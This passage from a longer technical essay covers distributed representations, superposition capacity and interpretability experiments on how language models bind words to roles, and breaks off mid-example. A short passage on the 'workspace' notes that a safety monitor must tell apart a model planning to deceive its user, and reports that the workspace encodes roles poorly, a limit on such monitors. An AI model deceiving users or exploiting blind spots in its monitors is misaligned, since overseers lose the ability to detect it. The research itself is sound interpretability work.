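Pineda's group has simulated these memories on ordinary computers, and Hernández and colleagues note that parallel hardware was not available. Pineda's objection that neural networks on such computers only simulate overlap therefore also applies to his own memories. He assigns these networks zero entropy, like the Turing machine. By that standard his table also has zero entropy, because as a row of 28 cells, each either marked or blank, it is completely determinate.

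Pineda could reply that the extended machine specifies a new kind of device that someone could build, while connectionists have never described a way of computing that doesn't rely on a Turing machine. He thinks they can't just point to the brain, because they would have to describe its computing in terms of the same networks. But a set of units with weighted connections also specifies a device, and engineers have built such devices. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron machine of the late 1950s, for example, stored its connection strengths in motor-driven dials.

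A better defence, which also covers neural networks, is that determinacy depends on what we take the basic words to be, as with the rotated patterns for "cat" and "dog". The table is determinate if the basic words are single marks and indeterminate if they are functions. This is true on any hardware, though an ordinary computer can't match the speed of acting on every cell at once.

Pineda also considers whether an indeterminate format is just a determinate one that a machine explores along many paths. He replies that such a machine would have to follow very many paths and keep copies of the memory to avoid losing information, so the trade-off would remain. For the two-digit register, for example, it would have to go through about 2⁵¹⁴ functions.

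### Who supplies the meaning

A format that depends on conventions of interpretation needs an interpreter, and in *The Mode of Computing* Pineda argues that for any artificial computer the interpreter is a person. He adapts the computer scientist Allen Newell's scheme, in which a computer has levels that run from physics at the bottom, through circuits and symbols, to knowledge at the top. Newell thought that knowledge emerged from the symbols, but Pineda places it in the minds of the people who use the machine. The machine turns some marks into others, and people decide whether 1247 stands for four numbers or for four features of a handwritten seven.

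On this view, neither separate cells nor shared ones give a symbol its meaning.

Pineda thinks brains are different because the same individual both computes and interprets. He concludes from this that natural computing must be more powerful than a Turing machine in at least this respect, though he doesn't know how it works. His conclusion depends on the premise that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding them, a premise Newell denied.

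## Why composition and superposition compete for capacity

Pineda's tables hold many patterns in few cells, but they also accept patterns that nobody stored. In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a related trade-off in neural networks. Olah argues that people use the term "distributed representation" for two different strategies. Composition represents an object by several features at once, such as its colour and its shape. Superposition, as Olah uses the term, is an overcomplete code, with more features than units. The two compete because a network has a limited number of states. Codes that only rotate a local one, like the rotated patterns for "cat" and "dog", don't count as either, since rotation doesn't change how many features fit.

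### Four codes for coloured shapes

Olah borrows four example codes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who published them in 1989. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which makes sixteen kinds of object, and each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Thorpe's local code has one unit for each kind. Four of the sixteen units are:

```
               green   green   red     red
               square  circle  square  circle
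green square     1       0       0       0
green circle     0       1       0       0
red square       0       0       1       0
red circle       0       0       0       1
```

We can compare codes by what a linear readout can select from them. A linear readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the results, and responds if the total is above a threshold. A single unit in the next layer of a network can do this. A linear readout can select any set of objects from the local code, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. The local code can also represent several objects at once, but it needs sixteen units, and what a network learns about green squares doesn't carry over to green circles.

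A linear readout can select everything red too, by adding up the four units for red objects. Olah points out that the code still has no feature for "red", so successfully reading out a property doesn't show that the network has a feature for it.

Thorpe's next code has separate units for colours and shapes, eight in all:

```
               green   red   square  circle
green square     1      0      1       0
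green circle     1      0      0       1
red square       0      1      1       0
red circle       0      1      0       1
```

This code is compositional, so anything the network learns about "green" applies to every green object. A readout can select any colour, any shape or any single combination, but it can't select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. Call its weights for black, white, circle and triangle b, w, c and t, and its threshold θ. Accepting the first two combinations requires b + c > θ and w + t > θ, so the four weights must add up to more than 2θ. Rejecting the other two requires b + t ≤ θ and w + c ≤ θ, so their sum must also be at most 2θ, which is impossible. The code also has the binding problem, because a red circle with a green square turns on the same units as a red square with a green circle.

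Four units are enough if each object simply gets one of the 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns:

```
               A  B  C  D
green square   0  1  1  0
green circle   1  0  0  1
red square     0  1  0  1
red circle     1  0  1  0
```

This dense code is overcomplete superposition at its maximum. A readout can still pick out any one object, but usually not a colour or a shape. In this table, the patterns of the two green objects add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those of the two red objects, so by the same argument as before, no readout can accept both greens and reject both reds. The code also can't represent two objects together, because a green square with a green circle turns on all four units, which is another object's pattern. One object's pattern has every unit off, so the code can't represent an empty scene.

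Thorpe's remaining code mixes the strategies. Colours share one group of units and shapes share another:

```
               A  B  C  D  E  F
green square   1  1  0  1  1  0
green circle   1  1  0  0  1  1
red square     0  1  1  1  1  0
red circle     0  1  1  0  1  1
```

Units A and B together represent green, and D and E represent square. If A and C represent black, and A, B and C represent white, then A + B − C equals 2 for green and at most 1 for the other colours, so a readout can select green whatever the shape. This code uses six units instead of eight, but it can no longer represent two colours at once, because green and red together look like white.

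### Counting the states

Olah explains the competition by counting states. A network of m binary units has 2ᵐ states. If n features can combine freely, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each needs its own state, so n can't exceed m. Features that never occur together need only one state each, so up to 2ᵐ of them fit, although retrieving them takes a non-linear step such as a threshold.

People often credit distributed representations both with generalising to new combinations and with storing more features than there are units. Olah argues that these benefits come from different strategies, and that using one more leaves less capacity for the other.

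Most sets of features are somewhere between combining freely and never combining. For 1,000 features, the count depends on how many can be active at the same time:

| Most features active at once | Combinations | Binary units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 10 |
| 3 | about 167 million | 28 |
| 10 | about 2.7 × 10²³ | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |

When features are sparse, only a few are active at a time, so most of the combinations that free composition would allow never occur. The network can use the states it would have reserved for those combinations to store other features.

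### Symbols that share units, and ghosts

Counting states gives the minimum number of units needed, but not a practical way to use them. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, analysed a simple scheme that several neural network models of the time had used. Each symbol has its own set of units. The memory stores a symbol by turning on all of that symbol's units, and a symbol counts as present if all its units are on.

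With four units, for example, six symbols can each be assigned a different pair of units: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Storing AB alone causes no trouble, but storing both AB and BC turns on A and C, so AC also seems to be stored. Rosenfeld and Touretzky call such a symbol a ghost. Ghosts are the same kind of error as the extra functions in Pineda's table.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky calculated how many different symbols a memory of N units can represent if it must hold k of them at once. In every scheme they studied, this number grows roughly exponentially with N/k. With 200 units and five symbols stored at a time, their formula for random patterns of a fixed size gives about 1.2 million possible symbols with a 1% chance that any ghost appears, compared with 200 symbols for a local code.

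A comparison scheme with separate memory divides the 200 units into five slots of 40 and puts one symbol in each. Twenty units in a slot hold a binary number, and the other twenty hold its opposite, with every 0 and 1 exchanged, so that no symbol's active units are a subset of another's. This allows 2²⁰ symbols, about one million, and never produces a ghost. A reader that also checked which units are off could use all 40 units for the number, which would allow 2⁴⁰ symbols, about a trillion.

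Both schemes need less space than the local code because they use combinations of units and hold few symbols at once, so the saving does not depend on overlap. The slots achieve it in what Pineda would call a determinate format. The drawback of slots is that a symbol has a different pattern in each one, so a reader must check all five to find it. Anything learned about the symbol in one slot also has to be made available in the others, as with van der Velde and de Kamps's copies of the word "cat".

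Rosenfeld and Touretzky also tested their theory on DCPS, a network by Touretzky and Hinton that applied if-then rules to triples of letters. Its memory had 2,000 units for 15,625 possible triples, and each triple used about 28 of them. It could hold 48 triples before the chance of a ghost reached 1%, close to the 51 the theory predicted for unstructured patterns. Building the patterns from letters, which allowed triples to be taken apart again, therefore reduced capacity only slightly. Smolensky later showed that this memory is a special case of a tensor product.

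### Directions that are almost orthogonal

If units can have any level of activity, features can be directions instead of sets of units. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Choosing each number in a vector at random from +1/√d and −1/√d is one way to get them. Every vector then has length 1 and, as with Smolensky's random roles, the dot product of two vectors is typically about 1/√d in size.

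Suppose a network with 1,000 units stores 10,000 features in this way and represents a situation by adding the vectors of the active ones. A feature's dot product with the sum should be 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. Each of the other active features adds an error of about 0.03, which may be positive or negative. These errors partly cancel, so k of them usually come to about √(k/1,000). If a readout treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that the feature is present, the results are:

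| Active features | Typical crosstalk | Absent features that seem present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 on average |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 62 |
| 100 | 0.32 | about 560 |

Having ten times as many features as units is harmless when ten features are active at once, but when a hundred are active, most of the features that seem to be active are not.

Simulations give similar limits. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) reports that a sum can hold about 25, 50 and 100 retrievable random vectors at 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, or roughly ten dimensions per vector. The vocabulary in that test was only twice as large as the set of stored vectors, and with a larger one, crosstalk would be more likely to make an absent item look stored. Capacity also depends on the kind of vector. In *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*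 (2020), which used a database of 1,000 vectors, one scheme with sparse binary vectors switched abruptly from failure to almost perfect retrieval as the number of dimensions grew.

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) explains why many schemes that store items by adding vectors have the same capacity, about half a bit per neuron. An ordinary binary cell stores a whole bit, so these schemes are not especially compact. Their advantage is that a network can apply one operation to all the stored items at once.

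### Guarantees and compressed sensing

The table shows typical crosstalk, not the worst case. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many dimensions would guarantee accurate readings whichever k features are active. If no two vectors have a dot product larger than μ, the total error is less than kμ, so setting μ to ε/k keeps the error below ε. Random vectors achieve this for m features in about k² log m dimensions, times a constant that depends on ε.

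For ten active features, a maximum error of 0.5 and a 1% risk that the random choice fails, the formula in the proof gives about 18,400 units for 10,000 features, which is more than if each feature had its own unit. For ten million features, it gives only 29,500 units. The number of units required grows logarithmically with the total number of features, but doubling the number of active features quadruples it.

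A non-linear decoder can do better. One such decoder comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Of all the combinations of features that could have produced the activity, it picks the one whose feature values have the smallest total. Suppose features a, b and c have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activity is (0.6, 0.8). Dot products give readings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features seem to be present. The activity could come from 0.6 of a and 0.8 of b, a total of 1.4, or from c alone, a total of 1, so the decoder picks c. This is right if features are sparse and wrong if a and b occurred together.

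With such a decoder, about k log(m/k) units are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) units, which is far more when k is large. This holds even if the network reads a feature with a different vector from the one that represents it, and adding a threshold to each readout makes little difference. A network can therefore store features as directions with far fewer units than it needs to read them with dot products, though researchers often treat the two as the same hypothesis.

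Overlap also makes networks hard to compare. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks that store the same n features in m units, each using its own random directions. When m is much smaller than n, standard similarity measures applied to the units' activity give a score of about m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 units, the networks would score about 0.1 even though they represent the same features. In simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more. Recovering the features before comparing the networks removed the discrepancy, as long as the features were sparse enough.

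### What small networks learn

None of this shows that networks choose to store features in this way when they learn. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in 2022 that small ones do, and much of the current research started from their toy models. Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to compress it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it as

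x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, with errors on more important features counting more.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features orthogonally and ignores the rest, regardless of sparsity. With the ReLU, the number of features it represents depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five in a pentagon.

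A network with one dimension for two equally important features can store x₁ and always guess the average for x₂. Or it can store h = x₁ − x₂, and read x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both readings are exact, because the ReLU removes the negative crosstalk. If both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. When each feature is active with probability p, the average error is p²/3 for sharing the dimension and p/3 − p²/4 for ignoring x₂, so sharing is better if p is below 4/7. Its error is about nine times smaller at p = 0.1 and four times larger at p = 1. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between solutions.

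They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. If Wᵢ is the vector for feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, its share is

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

A feature with its own direction has a share of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has a share of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Three features at 120 degrees to each other have 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ each. When the networks had many equally important features, the shares clustered at a few such fractions, including ¾ for features at the corners of a tetrahedron and ⅖ for those at the corners of a pentagon. The researchers thought this regular geometry was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

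We can learn more about how superposition competes with composition from features that tend to occur together. In one test, the network had ten dimensions for two sets of ten features, and all the features in a set were always active together. It made the features within each set almost orthogonal and let the two sets overlap. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. So the network saved space by overlapping only the features it didn't have to combine, as we would expect from the counting argument. When there was too little room even for this, it merged features that always occurred together into one.

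Training also affects how much features overlap. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which had 1,000 features, the overlap changed with the strength of weight decay, a training rule that shrinks connections. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were either fully represented or hardly at all.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their findings apply to real networks. The toy models depend on sparsity, and there is some evidence of sparsity in large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activity into features, to describe the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active on any one piece of text. However, the method rewards sparse descriptions, so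 this is not independent proof that the model's own features are sparse.

### Computing with features that share units

A network must also derive new features from the ones it stores. The simplest case is a conjunction, such as "black and cat", which is active only if both of its parts are. If features are 0 or 1, a single unit can compute one conjunction as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Covering every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 units.

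In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) found a way to use far fewer units. They connect each unit to a random subset of the features and subtract 1 from the sum of its inputs, so that it becomes active only when at least two of its features are active. To check for "black" and "cat" together, a readout averages all the units whose subsets include both. If both are present, all these units are active. If "cat" is present without "black", one of these units becomes active only when its subset includes another active feature, which is rare if features are sparse.

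About m^(2/3) units are enough for the conjunctions of m features, even when the input features share units. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, while the number of pairs is about 500 billion. The formula gives only a rate of growth, because it omits factors that grow slowly with m but could still be large at this size. Crosstalk would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce it, allowing the network to carry out long computations.

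Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds. They consider a network that has to compute a particular list of m′ conjunctions, with both inputs and outputs in overcomplete superposition. The connection strengths have to specify which of the very many possible lists the network computes, which takes about m′ log m′ bits. Since n units have about n² connections from one layer to the next, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). This argument is like Olah's, but it counts the possible settings of the connections instead of the states of the units.

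A layer of n units can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, even though it could represent exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit, and a later study found one of its techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. The method of Hänni and colleagues doesn't violate the bound when it covers all pairs, because it then performs the same computation every time and the readout selects the pair.

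Both results assume that features are sparse and either present or absent. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a large share of the features in real networks are sparse. They suggest that networks may partly use dense, more compositional codes.

They also proved that a linear readout can find every pairwise conjunction in an untrained layer with random connections, if the layer is wide enough. A researcher could therefore find a readout for "black cat" in a network that never uses the combination.

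## Do trained language models build symbol structures?

An engineer could use Smolensky's tensor products to build a network whose vectors have recoverable constituents, but nobody builds language models that way. Their developers train them to predict text, and training determines the format of the vectors. The two positions therefore disagree partly about a question of fact, namely whether ordinary trained networks contain constituents and whether these constituents affect what the networks do.

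Test scores can't show whether a network builds symbol structures, so researchers have to examine its internal representations. A network may succeed by using a shortcut. Vegner and colleagues point out that it could also fail despite having systematic representations, because a later component doesn't use them properly. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) give the example of a program that represents colour and shape separately but calls a blue circle red because it assigns blue a low probability.

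### Fitting a formula to a network's vectors

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive attempt so far to answer this question. They replace a network's own vectors with tensor products and check whether the network still works.

The simplest case is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that QMZ becomes ZMQ. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and where.

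The researchers begin by choosing a role scheme, which is a guess about what counts as a position. For the list QMZC, they tried these:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| From both ends | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| No positions | present | present | present | present |

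Next they write down a formula for the vector of any list,

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b.

The part in brackets is an ordinary tensor product representation, with letters as fillers. W and b stretch, rotate and shift it to match the size and orientation of the network's vectors. The researchers then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's vector for each list is as close as possible to the network's. Finally, they give the decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's and count how often it writes the whole list correctly.

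They trained ten copies of the network. When positions were counted from both ends, the decoder was right on at least 99.98% of the test lists in every copy. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense because the task starts with the last letter. The method failed without positions.

Such a good fit was not inevitable, because the formula can only produce vectors that are related in regular ways. If positions count from the left, for example, the vectors for four lists must satisfy

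QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ.

Subtracting the vector for QS from the vector for a list that starts with Q, then adding the vector for VS, replaces Q with V in first place because the two S's cancel. A network that gave each list an arbitrary vector would break this rule. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested such sums on networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers. In 99.2% of cases, the candidate closest to the result was the list the rule predicts.

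McCoy and colleagues repeated the replacement test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. The scheme that counts from both ends had an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. The neighbour scheme did worse every time, although it has 729 roles rather than 21 and so many more numbers to adjust. When they trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the order of the input is irrelevant, the scheme with no positions worked fairly well. These networks seem to develop role structure mainly when the task requires it, which partly provides the account of development that Chalmers thought connectionists still lacked.

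### The full stop as a record of the sentence

A large language model represents a sentence with many vectors rather than a single one. Each of its layers has a vector for every word, part of a word or punctuation mark. These models are Transformers, networks in which the vector at one position can include information from earlier positions. A sentence's full stop comes last, so its vector could contain a record of the whole sentence.

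McCoy and colleagues tested this in seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reproduce the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. The decoders were perfect on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", usually above 85% accurate on lists of three to five nouns, and usually above 50% accurate on more complicated sentences, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

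The researchers then gave these decoders vectors from a fitted formula. On the simple sentences accuracy was perfect, and on the lists it was about the same as with the real vectors. On the complicated sentences, the decoders did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones they had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 0.96 with the formula's vectors and 0.71 with the real ones.

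McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the real vectors have a role-and-filler structure with added noise. The decoder would have learned to rely on the structure because it was the dependable part, and the formula's vectors would be easier to decode because they have the same structure without the noise.

This explains why the decoder can read the formula's vectors at all, but the size of the gain may have another cause. The formula starts from the correct list of words and positions, so its vector includes every adjective, even one that the model's own vector has lost. The difference between 0.71 and 0.96 may therefore partly reflect information missing from the model's vector at the full stop, as well as imprecision in how that vector stores the rest.

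Zhang and McCoy measured how well their formula fit the vectors without using a decoder. On simple sentences, it accounted for over 60% of the variation in the full-stop vectors of three language models, and over 90% for models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors. A considerable part of a language model's full-stop vector may therefore be unrelated to which word is the subject, verb or object.

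Another surprise was that roles counting words from both ends fit the complicated sentences much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject". The researchers suspected this was because their decoders had learned to write words in order. They trained new ones to write a grammatical analysis instead, but word order still fit better. The full stop seems to hold something more like a numbered list of words than a tree of phrases.

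### Replacing the input of GPT-OSS

These results leave open whether a language model uses the structure itself, since the decoders were separate networks. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, with six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, in which the model picks the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
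- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes/no question

They replaced the model's vectors for the input with the formula's vectors at every position and in all 25 layers, leaving only the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the formula's vectors.

The best role scheme assumed that each word's vector also holds all the earlier words. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "the", "spy" and "helped", each with a role that gives the word's grammatical position and the position of the vector holding it. Average accuracy with this scheme was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own word did worse. This format is far from determinate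 by Pineda's standard, because each vector holds many words and each word is in many vectors.

The experiment shows that GPT-OSS can work out its answers from vectors with this structure. It doesn't show how the model builds such vectors, because the formula supplied them at every layer. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

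### Editing one constituent

If a vector is a sum of bound words, it should be possible to change one word without changing the others. To change the last letter of QMZ to U, the researchers take the network's vector, subtract the formula's vector for "Z in third place" and add its vector for "U in third place". The same edit turned "cats chase dogs" into "cats chase cats" in the small matrix earlier, but nobody designed this network to allow it. The edit changes every number in the vector, because no part of the vector belongs to the third letter alone.

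The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with about 100 examples of each. On average, the model gave the correct answer for the edited input 90.3% of the time. For example, the answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. An edit that changes the 3 to an 8 should change the model's answer to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

Other edits kept the words and changed their positions. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the present-tense task, such moves succeeded 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. Moving a relative clause sometimes also required the model to change a verb from singular to plural.

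Editing the vector at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Edits that moved a word did much worse unless the researchers also changed the vectors at later positions. So in this model, a word's identity is stored mostly at its own position, while information about structure is spread across the sentence.

Since word order had fit the full stops so well, the edits might have been changing only the order. To check, the researchers compared two sentences:

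- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. The edit calculated for each sentence worked every time on that sentence and never on the other, whereas it should have worked on both if only word order mattered. The difference was smaller in some of the eight comparisons. In the weakest, which used relative clauses, the edit calculated for the other sentence still worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other, compared with 98% and 100% for the sentence's own edit. GPT-OSS therefore seems to use grammatical positions in these tasks, with some influence from word order.

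### Whether the edits show that constituents are causes

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a constituent which exists only as a component of a sum is imaginary and can't cause anything. The edits are good evidence against this, because changing one component while keeping the rest the same changes the output in the way that component's meaning predicts.

The researchers calculated the change from the formula, using the same vector for "polite" in a given role whatever the other words were. If they had instead copied vectors from a run on the other sentence, a critic could object that any network would then act as if it had received that sentence. Because one calculated change works in many sentences, the component must make about the same contribution in each, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's other requirement for a constituent.

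Fodor requires that a token of the part occur whenever the whole does. If that means a separately active pattern for each word, the edits don't meet his condition. Someone who insists on this reading now has to say what such a pattern would explain that the component doesn't. The evidence also has a more practical gap, because the researchers edited every layer of GPT-OSS at once and so put each layer's constituents in place themselves. The results show that the answer depends on these constituents, but not that the constituents in one layer produce those in the next.

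A change in the output can also mislead. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model reports about roles from the representation it uses to assign them. They studied the workspace, a small part of a model's activity that other researchers had found they could translate into words. A safety monitor that reads the workspace would need to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same concepts.

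In three language models, a linear readout of the full activity identified almost perfectly whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted upon. A readout of the workspace was less accurate than a readout of a random part of the activity of the same size. In two of the models, pushing the activity along a direction associated with a role changed whom the model named as the agent. But the push was no better than control pushes at changing which person the model had bound to the role. It shifted the answer in much the same way whichever role the person had in the sentence.

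Steering a model towards an answer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The edits to GPT-OSS are harder to explain as steering, because the model had to produce a complete and often quite different output, such as a new product or a sentence with a different verb form. The workspace results also suggest that a model's activity contains information about who did what to whom, but not in the part that is easiest to put into words.

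### Combinations that the formula has not seen

Good replacements and successful edits still don't prove that a network composes words with roles. It could have unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, each pair can have its own cell in the grid of products, and W can map each cell to any vector, so the formula works as a lookup table.

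McCoy and colleagues showed that this can happen. They built an encoder that assigns a random vector to every pair of a letter and a position, so the vectors for "C in second place" and "C in third place" have nothing in common. The formula reproduced the encoder's vectors well, but it failed completely on pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it, because those vectors could not be predicted from the others.

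They used the same test on trained networks. When fitting the formula, they left out every list that contained certain pairs, such as C in third place, and then tested the formula on lists with those pairs. The network had seen these pairs in training, so the test measures how it represents them, not whether it can handle new ones.

Suppose a list contains three letter-position pairs that were left out. Even a formula with no information about those pairs might let the decoder place the other letters correctly and identify the three that remain. Three letters can fill three places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so guessing would succeed one time in six. For n missing pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

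Nearly all the networks beat it clearly when several pairs were missing, including all seven language models at their full stops and GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. The exceptions were arithmetic, the ordinary Transformer on the task of alternating between the two ends of a list, and the first layer of some language models. In a preliminary test on arithmetic with two missing pairs, accuracy was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence for composition is weakest on arithmetic, which is odd because arithmetic is the most traditional symbolic task of the six.

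The researchers also had to add a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than necessary, which makes it harder for the formula to work as a lookup table. At full stops in three language models, with five pairs missing, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The result still stands, because a penalty can't make a formula predict vectors that have no pattern. But the need for the penalty shows that a formula can fit a network closely and still miss the regularity in its vectors.

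### What a good fit leaves open

The experimenters supplied the roles. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a procedure for each task that labels every word with its place. In arithmetic, a label could be "the second digit, which is negative, in an expression that so far contains a plus sign". Such a label already includes part of the analysis needed to understand the expression. A formula can also fit the network while containing information the network doesn't use. For example, if a network only counts positions from the left, a formula that counts from both ends will still fit, because the count from the right can go unused. The fit therefore shows that some role structure is enough to reproduce the vectors, but not that the network uses these particular roles.

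A good fit also doesn't identify the method of binding. McCoy and colleagues note that Plate's holographic representations and the other main schemes of this type are all special cases of their formula, with suitable choices of W. The formula can also imitate addition. If every filler and role vector includes an extra number fixed at 1, the grid contains the filler and the role alongside their products, and W can keep just those two. So for a vector that holds one word and its position, a good fit is no evidence that the network multiplies anything. The vector at a full stop is different because it holds the whole sentence, and a plain sum of words and positions would be the same whatever the word order.

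The structure is also flat. Each word has a role, but the phrase "the polite tourists" has no vector of its own in the analysis. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for "(A and B) and C", the representation of "A and B" can be part of a larger one. Tensor products allow this kind of nesting, but McCoy and colleagues used only single words, letters and numbers as fillers. They have found evidence that language models have constituents, but not yet that these constituents can contain others.

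### Binding by matching tags

Language models also have ways to connect words without putting them in one vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages, such as one that puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for Bob's city. They propose that the model adds one tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors for "Alice" and "France", and a different one to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". On this account, the model answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

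To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many passages. They then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's, which should exchange the tags and leave the countries as they were. In a version of the language model LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, the share of answers that agreed with the passage changed as follows:

| Change | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
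|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The theory predicts the recovery in the last row, because exchanging both pairs of tags restores the original matches. Random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect. Changing the positions of the words inside the model also made little difference, so the tags are not simply records of position. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, and tags from one task also worked in other tasks. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

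Adding tags like these works only because each word has its own vector. If the model added all four vectors, the total would be Alice, France, Bob, Thailand and two copies of each tag, and it would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand. The scheme therefore combines the two formats in dispute. A word and its tag overlap in one vector, while different words are in separate places, like computer records that share a key.

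Tags don't fully explain how models find items either. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a prevailing view in which a model finds an item by the position of its group, such as "the second person mentioned", and proposes two further mechanisms for cases where this becomes unreliable as groups are added. One finds the group that contains the word in the question. The other follows a pointer from the item back to itself. The first can't work if the answer comes before the word from the question in the group, because a language model reads from left to right and the answer's vector can't contain information about a later word.

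### Variables and pointers

A symbol system also needs variables, which stand for whatever fills a position. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "sun pen sun, cup key cup, hat box". The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "hat". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "box". The words were random, so associations between them couldn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

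Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components of a Transformer that carry information from one position to another. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last word as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats. Heads in the middle layers use the sequence of A's and B's to predict which variable comes next. Heads in the later layers find the word this variable stands for in the new example. This last step resembles a program following an address to the data stored there, as with the addresses of "kitten" and "ten".

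The evidence comes from pairs of prompts like these:

- sun pen sun, cup key cup, hat box
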